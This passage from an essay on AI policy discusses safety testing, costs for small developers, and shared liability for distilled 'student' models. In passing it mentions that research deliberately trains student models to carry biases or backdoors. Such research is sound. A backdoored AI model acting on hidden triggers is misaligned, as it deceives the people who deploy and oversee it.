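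Requiring the student's developer to test it resembles the rule for generic drugs. A generic manufacturer has to show that its product is equivalent to the original, even though another company did the original research. Williams and colleagues suggest that a modified model might similarly have to meet its original's safety benchmarks. Those benchmarks would be weaker evidence of equivalence than the drug tests are. A generic drug has the same active ingredient as the original, but B and A have different weights and can behave differently on anything the benchmarks leave out.

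### The cost to small developers and researchers

A full safety assessment could be far too expensive for C. If it cost 50,000 dollars, that would be 50 times C's compute bill but only 0.01 per cent of A's. A fairer rule would require anyone who releases a general-purpose student to run a short refusal test, and to run a full assessment only if the student reaches a fixed level of dangerous ability. Even the short test would be hard to enforce everywhere, since Hugging Face alone hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025.

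Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and with duties on the original developers, and regulate later developers only if enough evidence of harm from modified models emerges. They found surprisingly few documented cases of such harm. This is weak evidence that modified models are safe, because reports of misuse rarely establish whether the model had been modified. It is still a good reason to begin with light duties, such as naming the teacher model and publishing the results of a refusal test.

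Duties on the original developers also have drawbacks. A laboratory that was responsible for every student model might forbid all training on its outputs or stop publishing weights, which would strengthen the largest companies. Research would suffer too, because most experiments on inherited traits need open models, and many involve deliberately training student models to have biases or backdoors. New York's original act exempted universities from its duties when they were doing academic research. An exemption like that is worth keeping, as long as a company cannot use it to release a commercial product through a university partner.

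### Sharing liability

Liability after an accident would cover harms that no test had anticipated. If C alone is liable for $1 million of harm and has assets of $50,000, the injured people lose most of their compensation, and C has little financial reason to guard against losses it can't pay. Making A's laboratory and B share the liability would add companies that can pay and give them a reason to disclose faults.

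Unlimited shared liability would be harsh on companies that publish models openly. If 1,000 strangers each trained a student model on B's answers, and each student had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 million of harm, B's expected bill would be $1 million. That is a third of what B spent on training, for products it had never seen. Making each company liable for its own failures would be fairer: the laboratory for hiding a fault it knew about, the data supplier for a false label, and C for skipping a cheap test.

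Contracts could undo this division. Williams and colleagues note that terms of service can make one side cover the other's liability, and a large laboratory could insist on such a clause with every customer. The law could refuse to enforce the clause for faults the laboratory had concealed. An injured person would still have to prove which company's failure caused the harm, and that would be difficult after two rounds of distillation. A court could presume the company that released the student model was at fault unless it produced its test records, which would give even a small developer a good reason to keep them.
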